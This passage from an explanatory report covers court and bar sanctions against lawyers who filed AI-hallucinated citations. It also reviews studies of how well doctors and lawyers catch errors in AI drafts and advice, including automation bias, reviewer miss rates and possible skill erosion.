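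England's High Court considered an even harsher penalty in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the June 2025 decision that confirmed lawyers' duty to check AI research. The court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister who denied using AI had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can mean prison, but they did not start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. They referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that someone who deliberately put false material before a court to interfere with justice could face a criminal charge with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

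Penalties in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case with sanction orders in December 2025 and March 2026, totaled $110,204.38, the largest amount involving an American lawyer in the database as of October. Someone had deleted the fake cases from the filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the court called this a coverup.

Appeals courts have also suspended lawyers from appearing before them. The table lists three strong sanctions from the spring of 2026, as Charlotin and Vaquill describe them.

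| Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ibach v. Stewart*, April | Alabama Supreme Court | $17,200 in costs, a ban on filing and a referral to the bar |
| *Payne v. State*, May | Georgia Supreme Court | Six months' suspension from appearing before the court and 12 hours of legal education |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June | Federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit | $2,500 for each lawyer, six months' suspension from practice before the court, and two years of certifications by their firm |

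A lawyer under this kind of suspension keeps their license and can still practice in other courts. *Payne* was unusual because invented cases also appeared in a trial judge's order. The Georgia court threw out that order and sent the case back.

A lawyer's mistake can also hurt the client. A federal judge in New York imposed "case-terminating" sanctions over one attorney's false citations. Such sanctions end a case because of misconduct, usually with a loss for the side responsible, and that loss could support a malpractice claim. The judge later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

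In many of these cases, the lawyer's response mattered as much as the original error. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit similarly told lawyers in *Lnu* that if they discover an error, they should immediately alert the court and the other side and disclose where the error came from.

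A bad correction can make things worse. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate description of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court didn't penalize the firm but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

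### How a sanction reaches the bar

California law requires notice to the State Bar when a court imposes most sanctions of $1,000 or more. In 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 over several motions that cited nonexistent cases and included fabricated quotations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* points out that the amount was one cent below the threshold.

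Giving judges this choice has some merit, because a notice can start an investigation that lasts months, and a judge may think a lawyer who made an honest mistake has learned enough from the fine. But the State Bar needs the notices to spot repeat offenders. If three judges each fined the same lawyer $999 without knowing about the others, none of the fines would trigger a notice. The legislature could fix this by requiring notice whenever a judge finds that a lawyer cited an invented case, whatever the fine.

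A federal judge in the same state may have made the opposite choice. In April 2026, the judge fined a lawyer in *Hill v. Workday* $1,001, an amount that is hard to explain except by the threshold.

Cases can also reach the bar without the mandatory notice, when judges refer lawyers directly or when opponents or clients complain. In *United States v. Hayes*, a California federal court ordered its sanctions notice sent to every state bar where the attorney was licensed, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*.

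The bar must then decide what the error reveals about the lawyer. In *People v. Crabill*, an early case, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day in November 2023. He had to serve only 90 days of the suspension if he completed probation. He had discovered before a hearing that the cases he cited were fake, said nothing, and then falsely blamed a legal intern.

California followed in 2026 by suspending Sepideh Ardestani, whose motion in a wage case cited decisions that didn't exist or didn't support the argument. Ardestani called the errors "typographical" and denied that AI had caused them. A federal judge imposed a $1,500 sanction. The State Bar Court then approved a one-year suspension, with all but 30 days stayed, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. The court treated Ardestani's lack of candor as aggravating, and 14 years without discipline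 and a sick father as mitigating. State Bar prosecutors had recently charged two other lawyers over alleged AI misuse.

In July 2026 a California State Bar Court judge explained why she had refused to send another fake-citation case to the alternative discipline program, which is for lawyers whose addiction or mental illness contributed to their misconduct. The attorney had offered no grounds for a referral, and the judge doubted there could be any, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. Her doubt makes sense if the cause was careless research, but a lawyer who stopped checking citations during a severe depression might have a better argument for a referral.

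Ohio's Supreme Court went further on November 24, 2026, when it indefinitely suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the city of Cleveland, her opponent, told a federal court that four cases in her brief did not exist. The court ordered her to produce them, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. She then brought three different cases to a hearing and admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

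The federal court fined her $7,500 in October 2025, 13 months before the suspension. The AI case was one of five client matters behind the suspension, so the suspension doesn't show what penalty fake citations alone would have brought. Another of the five led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment over a roofing dispute unrelated to AI. That judgment is more than 80 times the fine, which gives some idea of how far a client's loss can exceed a court's penalty.

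### Must the other side report a fake case?

Opposing lawyers often discover invented citations, as Cleveland's did. In May 2026 the Virginia State Bar proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902, which addresses whether diligence and competence require a lawyer to identify misstatements of law or fact in an opponent's filing and tell the court (*VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902*, 2026). The draft also covers when a lawyer with reliable information about AI-hallucinated misstatements must report the opponent for discipline.

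Comments on proposed Opinion 1902 closed on July 10, and it still appears to be pending. Virginia's previous AI opinion, number 1901 on fees, took effect in November 2025 after the state's supreme court approved it, according to the Virginia State Bar's *Supreme Court of Virginia Amends Rules 1:15, 1A:9* (2025). If the court also approves 1902, that opinion will have the court's authority.

A duty to look up the opponent's cases would add little to what careful lawyers already do, since it is hard to answer an argument without reading the authorities behind it. California lawyers also have a financial reason to report an opponent's fabrications to the court. In *Noland*, the court fined the lawyer who filed them $10,000 but refused to award the other side any fees or costs, partly because its lawyer had not alerted the court, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K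 Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025).

Under the ABA's Model Rule 8.3, a lawyer must report another lawyer's violation to the bar if it raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty or fitness. Wilson's conduct at the hearing probably met that standard, but citing one invented case and withdrawing it with an apology the next day probably wouldn't. Requiring a report for every fake citation would send the bar too many minor cases and might discourage lawyers from admitting mistakes. Virginia also prohibits lawyers from threatening a disciplinary complaint solely to gain an advantage in a civil case, so a lawyer there can't offer not to report an opponent in return for a better settlement.

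Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch errors either. They may not have time to check, their clients may not want to pay for it, and they may be using AI in the same way. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue the case.

### Why a poor clinical judgment is harder to catch

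Doctors and nurses face the same kinds of consequences. The New Mexico Medical Board's penalties for misusing AI include mandatory retraining. But discipline in medicine is harder to count. Charlotin tracks courts and tribunals, so he may miss a medical board's order. And a board that punishes a doctor for a false AI-drafted note might call the offense inadequate record-keeping without mentioning AI.

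A board can act only after someone notices the mistake. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and if it doesn't, the lawyer can't defend the citation as correct. The brief is usually public, the opponent has a reason to attack it, and the judge may explain the error in a published decision.

A medical record is private, and nobody is paid to challenge each entry as the doctor makes it. If a patient gets worse, the disease may be the cause, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether the treatment was wrong.

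It is hard to trace a missed diagnosis to an AI tool. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss a serious diagnosis in 20 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain, and the number rises to 30 when they start following an AI tool too readily. The tool has caused ten more missed diagnoses, but nobody can tell which ten. For any one of the 30 patients, the chance that the tool made the difference is only one in three, so a medical board would struggle to prove that the tool caused the harm. The hospital could find the problem only by comparing large groups of patients.

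Some legal errors are also hard to detect, such as a real case cited for something it doesn't hold. In late 2025 an Illinois court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and a large firm to pay $49,500 over a brief with 14 misrepresented legal propositions, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Detecting invented facts can require searching the trial record. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who filed a murder appeal containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

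Some medical errors, however, are easy to prove. If an AI scribe's note describes an examination of the patient's legs and the recording shows that there wasn't one, a board can tell that the note is false without consulting an expert. The professions therefore differ partly because of the records they keep, and a clinic that deletes its recordings makes its errors harder to find.

### Have penalties reduced the errors?

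Penalties did not stop the early growth in these cases. At the end of 2025, the database held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Pfefferkorn also found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that it had persisted despite court orders and formal ethics opinions.

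The count then started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline may not be real, because decisions reach the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database, 944 of its 2,334 cases date from before 2026, yet it held only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin would then have added more than 200 older decisions after the year ended. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, though an addition of that size wouldn't necessarily erase the decline.

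Judges may also have stopped writing about every fake citation now that fake citations are familiar, and lawyers may be making more errors that a quick search doesn't reveal. Either would lower the count without making filings more accurate.

Even a complete count of decisions would not show how often lawyers make these errors. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many mistakes, the total would still rise fivefold. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. But the 40 million include many lawsuits that ended without anyone filing a legal brief, and the 955 leave out every fake citation that nobody noticed. Charlotin also thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", though his data can't show whether he is right.

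Researchers could get some evidence of whether penalties work by auditing a random sample of court filings from each year and comparing courts that impose heavy penalties with courts that mostly warn. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did a similar audit of scientific papers. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. For court filings, Charlotin has already built a reference checker, which found at least two hallucinations in a Kansas brief after the court had left open whether the brief contained any.

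There is good reason to doubt that ordinary fines change lawyers' behavior much. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes two hours that a lawyer could bill at $400 an hour. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case, that someone catches half of these, and that the fine is the median $3,000. Skipping the check then saves the lawyer $800 of time and costs an average of $30 in fines. The fine would have to reach $80,000 for the average cost to equal the time saved. A suspension, a lost client or a public reprimand of the kind Judge Manasco ordered could easily cost more than that.

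Few lawyers make this calculation. Some don't know that the software invents cases, and a penalty can't deter someone who sees no risk. In March 2026, the State Bar of California emailed its licensees that ignorance of hallucinations is no excuse (*COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations*, 2026). Other lawyers know the risk and believe they have checked, and a larger fine would help them only if it made them better at spotting mistakes.

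## Do professionals catch AI errors when they review?

Professionals often miss AI errors when they review. In the most direct test, primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed messages that researchers had mixed into a batch of AI drafts. In other experiments, wrong advice from software led doctors to give up correct answers. Reviewers do better when the software points to something they can inspect quickly, such as a spot on a scan. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on practicing lawyers. As AI tools improve, fewer errors reach clients and patients, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors the tools still make.

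### How often the tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, looked up legal documents before answering. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although vendors had advertised such tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The products have changed since then, so these figures are out of date.

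Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a later comparison, tested ChatGPT and three legal products on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Overall scores, which also counted sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Vendors volunteered for the study and could withdraw before publication, so weaker products may be missing.

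*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o.

A tool's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 contract disputes under Indian law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. On questions about a 2018 change in the law, the accuracy of all three fell to between 50% and 70%. The researchers had told the chatbots to answer like a supreme court judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated the confidence ratings.

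Some models guess when they don't know an answer, and others decline to give one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall and penalizes wrong guesses. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed on questions it could not answer correctly. The lowest rate in the ranking was 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, scored 67% for accuracy.

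The hallucination rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered two-thirds of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on half of the rest would be wrong on one question in six. A low rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly, since it could get one by declining most of them. A legal or medical tool that searches for documents may do better than the same model without search.

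Error rates for clinical tools depend heavily on the task. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on skin conditions. It answered 92.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 77.1% of open-ended questions about cases published after its training. Letting it search guidelines and textbooks raised the open-ended score to 80.5%. Both comparisons excluded questions for which the search had not found enough evidence, which were more than half of the total.

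Software for a narrower task can be much more accurate. In a randomized trial of a tool for examining lung tissue, the AI's prediction was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 readings, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026).

Some narrow tools perform poorly, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the clinical evidence, describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they see one patient at a time.

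### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors when they review AI-drafted messages, as many clinics now rely on them to do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors.

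On average, the 20 doctors failed to fix 66.6% of the four flawed drafts. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the flaw, and only one doctor fixed all four. California law lets a clinic omit the AI disclaimer from a message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed", and these doctors' reviews might well have qualified.

In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A clinic that evaluated its tool by asking its doctors would therefore have received mostly positive feedback.

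The sample was small. No real patient was waiting for a reply, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. But more than one draft in five was flawed, which gave them far more chances to notice that something was wrong with the tool than a doctor would have with software that makes one mistake in a hundred drafts.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots among them, nearly all the drafts needed edits before clinicians sent them. But an edited draft can still be wrong, because a doctor might shorten a long reply and make it friendlier without noticing that it recommends the wrong dose.

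Some faults are also hard to see in the text. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and left out follow-up questions (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). If a patient writes about a headache and the draft doesn't ask when it started, the doctor has to notice that the question is missing.

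### When the software gives bad advice

Doctors can also be misled when they use AI as an adviser. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI.

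Doctors who received unaltered AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for doctors with unaltered advice and 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations the second group received were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three.

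Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the training was not enough to protect these doctors from the AI's errors.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk while seeing suggestions on screen. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

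A second team tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). The table compares the results of the two experiments by the readers' experience. The mammography figures are from Sánchez.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right advice and with wrong advice | Brain scans rated as unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
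|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

More experienced readers did better in both experiments. The most experienced readers ignored the aneurysms that the AI falsely marked on brain scans, but more than half of their mammogram ratings were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The brain scan result comes from only 30 readings at each level of experience, so it is weak evidence that AI errors don't mislead experts.

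The size of the drop in the mammography experiment probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in real screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but not how often this happens at work.

Software can also mislead a reader by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Even so, the result suggests that people are reassured when they see no warning, much as a nurse might be by a low sepsis score.

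Wrong advice from a person can mislead doctors too. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion runs some of the same risk, but an AI system can advise thousands of doctors at once.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

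Many legal and medical tools now show their sources so that users can check each answer. Chanda and colleagues tested how this affects doctors by giving 16 questions to each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

With the tool, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong.

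In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, so deferring to the AI would have introduced an error. Doctors kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

Both groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations, so the cases with those citations may have been harder. But the gap is large, and it reveals a problem with the common advice to check sources. Doctors in this study did look at the sources, which sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer.

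A real, relevant source can still mislead. A treatment guideline for adults might support a drug that is unsafe for a child, so a doctor has to check whether the guideline applies to the patient as well as whether it recommends the drug. Similarly, a lawyer has to check whether a real case from another state applies.

### Where people and AI work well together

The evidence is much better for narrow tasks in which AI flags a possible problem and a clinician reviews it. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut scan-reading work by 44%, according to Sánchez. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. They probably would have been if doctors had been missing many cancers because the AI had overlooked them.

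In the lung tissue trial, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings after seeing the AI's prediction. They lost accuracy in 32 readings, and the researchers counted 12 of those as clear cases of adopting the AI's mistake. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, so most of its errors did not turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one.

Results for open-ended diagnosis are more mixed. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with ordinary resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care than doctors without it.

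Sánchez suggests a reason for the difference between scans and open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one independently. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would also fit legal work. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists but has to do research to check whether a memo has found the right legal theory.

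### What is known about lawyers

No published experiment appears to have given practicing lawyers AI drafts with planted errors and counted how many they caught. Williams (2026) studied the New York courts' AI rules and guidelines in *From Process to Evidence* and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. Lawyers must review AI output carefully and independently, but the profession has no shared measures of how well that review works.

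The closest evidence comes from law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level students to complete legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), which covered an earlier version of the study, reported 127 students and six tasks. Both tools improved the quality of work on four of the tasks, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five.

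The work that students submitted still contained hallucinations, 11 with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent. Vincent did not add to the number that students produced without AI. This is good evidence that a tool with access to real sources can produce safer work, but it doesn't show how well the students checked the output. The study doesn't report how many hallucinations there were before the students reviewed the work, so with o1-preview they might have caught 1 of 12 or 89 of 100.

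Students may also be worse checkers than lawyers, who know more law and could lose their licenses, but lawyers often work under greater time pressure. The court cases show that lawyers miss errors, but nobody knows how many they catch before filing.

Some of the errors that lawyers miss are subtle. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases for principles the cases did not support. In the defender's example, a tool described how Missouri courts treat temporary insanity, but the case it cited did not support that description. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

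### Does regular use of AI weaken a professional's own skill?

Reviewers need the skill to notice when a tool is wrong, and they may lose some of that skill if they leave most of the work to the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it, a relative fall of about 21%.

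Sánchez describes serious limits in the study. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so something else could have changed at the same time. For example, if doctors began using AI mainly for higher-risk patients, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

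Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt and might have recovered their old habits after a few weeks without one. The result is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is too weak to show that AI makes them less skilled.

An experiment with law students suggests the opposite. Four professors at the University of Minnesota had about 100 students summarize an unfamiliar area of law from five sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI for the summary did better on both tasks. The researchers suggest that a better summary gave them a stronger foundation for the second task, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of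 Human Legal Reasoning*.

These results are compatible. The students used AI for up to 75 minutes and had their improved summaries to refer to during the next task, while the doctors in Poland had worked with AI for weeks or months. The Minnesota researchers warn that long-term use could still weaken lawyers' skills or prevent new lawyers from developing them.

### Why review fails

Automation bias explains part of the problem. People who have seen a tool give many good answers reasonably start to trust it, and then trust its wrong answers too. Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

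Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets seldom appear. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day from a tool with a 1% error rate will receive about one flawed draft a week. If the doctor misses it and the patient doesn't complain, the tool will seem to have made no mistakes that week.

Time pressure makes this worse. In the last part of the Minnesota experiment, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. The researchers advise lawyers to avoid using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are mentally tired.

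When a tired colleague writes a careless note, the spelling and structure often suffer along with the facts, so the reader knows to slow down. A reader may not get that warning from an AI draft, which can give the wrong drug dose in a perfectly clear sentence.

Omissions, like the chest tightness missing from the AI scribe's note, give the reviewer nothing to question.

The reviewer may also be less accurate than the tool. AI products scored higher than the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions in Vals AI's comparison. When a lawyer's answer to such a question differs from the tool's, the lawyer may be right to accept the tool's. But the lawyer also has to recognize the remaining questions, on which the lawyer is right, and a general rule to use independent judgment doesn't help with that.

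### Fewer errors, and fewer of them caught

A more accurate AI tool can make the final work safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a clinic uses a tool that makes errors in 5% of the messages it drafts, and its doctors miss 40% of those errors. Out of 1,000 messages, 20 go out with an error. The clinic then buys a tool with a 1% error rate. The doctors come to trust it and its errors are subtler, so they miss 80% of them, but only 8 messages out of 1,000 now go out with an error.

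| In 1,000 drafts | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the doctors catch | 30 | 2 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 8 |
| Drafts reviewed for each error caught | 33 | 500 |

Patients are better off, since 8 errors reach them instead of 20, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the software. If the clinic stopped reviewing the newer tool's output, 10 errors would get through, half as many as with the older tool and its more careful reviewers.

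The miss rates in this example are hypothetical but plausible. The doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At that rate, about 33 of the older tool's 50 errors would have reached patients.

The doctors would also find only 2 errors in 1,000 drafts from the newer tool and might conclude that it is 99.8% accurate, when the true figure is 99%. A law firm that tests a contract tool on a sample could make the same mistake.

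The clinic may still have good reason to review, because one of the two errors the doctors catch might be a fatal dose, which counts as one error just as a wrong appointment time does. If the doctors had stayed as alert as they were with the older tool, they would have caught 6 of the 10 errors instead of 2.

Reviewers can also do harm by introducing errors into correct drafts. With the newer tool, 990 of the 1,000 drafts are correct. If the doctors introduce a mistake into three of them, they add more errors than they remove. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, so a person's changes may not always be improvements.

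### What helps reviewers

Reviewers who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. A doctor could decide what to tell a patient before opening the drafted reply, and a lawyer could write down the main issues in a contract before reading the summary. This should help most with noticing what the AI left out.

The experimental support for this advice is incomplete. The dermatology doctors all answered first, and their accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial supports using AI more clearly than it supports a particular order.

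Even reviewers who judge first can be too easily reassured by AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees read mammograms alone and then saw the AI's assessment. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI flagged something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Reviewers should probably be suspicious of a change in rating or confidence that they can't justify with a new fact.

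Explanations from the AI do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* reports that in a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. An explanation can be as wrong as the answer, and it gives the reader another reason to accept that answer. A link to the patient's record or the text of a case is more useful because the reviewer can check it independently.

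Software can find some errors that people overlook. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

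A lawyer could still use such a checker to decide which citations to read first. But all the models struggled with subtle errors, so a case might not support the argument even if the checker found no errors. A lawyer who stopped reading the cases because the checker found none would be showing automation bias toward the checker.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an approach in which software shows a reviewer both unsupported claims and omissions in a summary. This could alert a lawyer to an admission that the summary left out of hundreds of pages of testimony, but only if the software recognizes that the admission matters.

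The choice of reviewer also matters. In both imaging experiments, the most experienced readers were misled least by bad advice. In a law firm, the person who knows the case should check the AI's summary, because a junior lawyer who has never read the file can judge only whether it sounds sensible.

Finally, people may check more carefully after seeing a tool fail. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified AI citations. Those who had seen fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fakes. But it gives firms and clinics another reason to put known errors in practice drafts. Reviewers would see convincing mistakes before one reached a client or patient, and managers would learn how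 many their reviewers miss.

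## Can the duty to review be met in everyday work, and who answers when it cannot?

Lawyers and doctors can usually meet the duty to review, but careful checking may take up most of the time AI saves. The ABA lets lawyers bill for that checking but not for the time AI saved them. If a doctor misses an AI error, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds the doctor responsible. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants hospitals and AI developers to share the liability.

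### Does checking use up the time saved?

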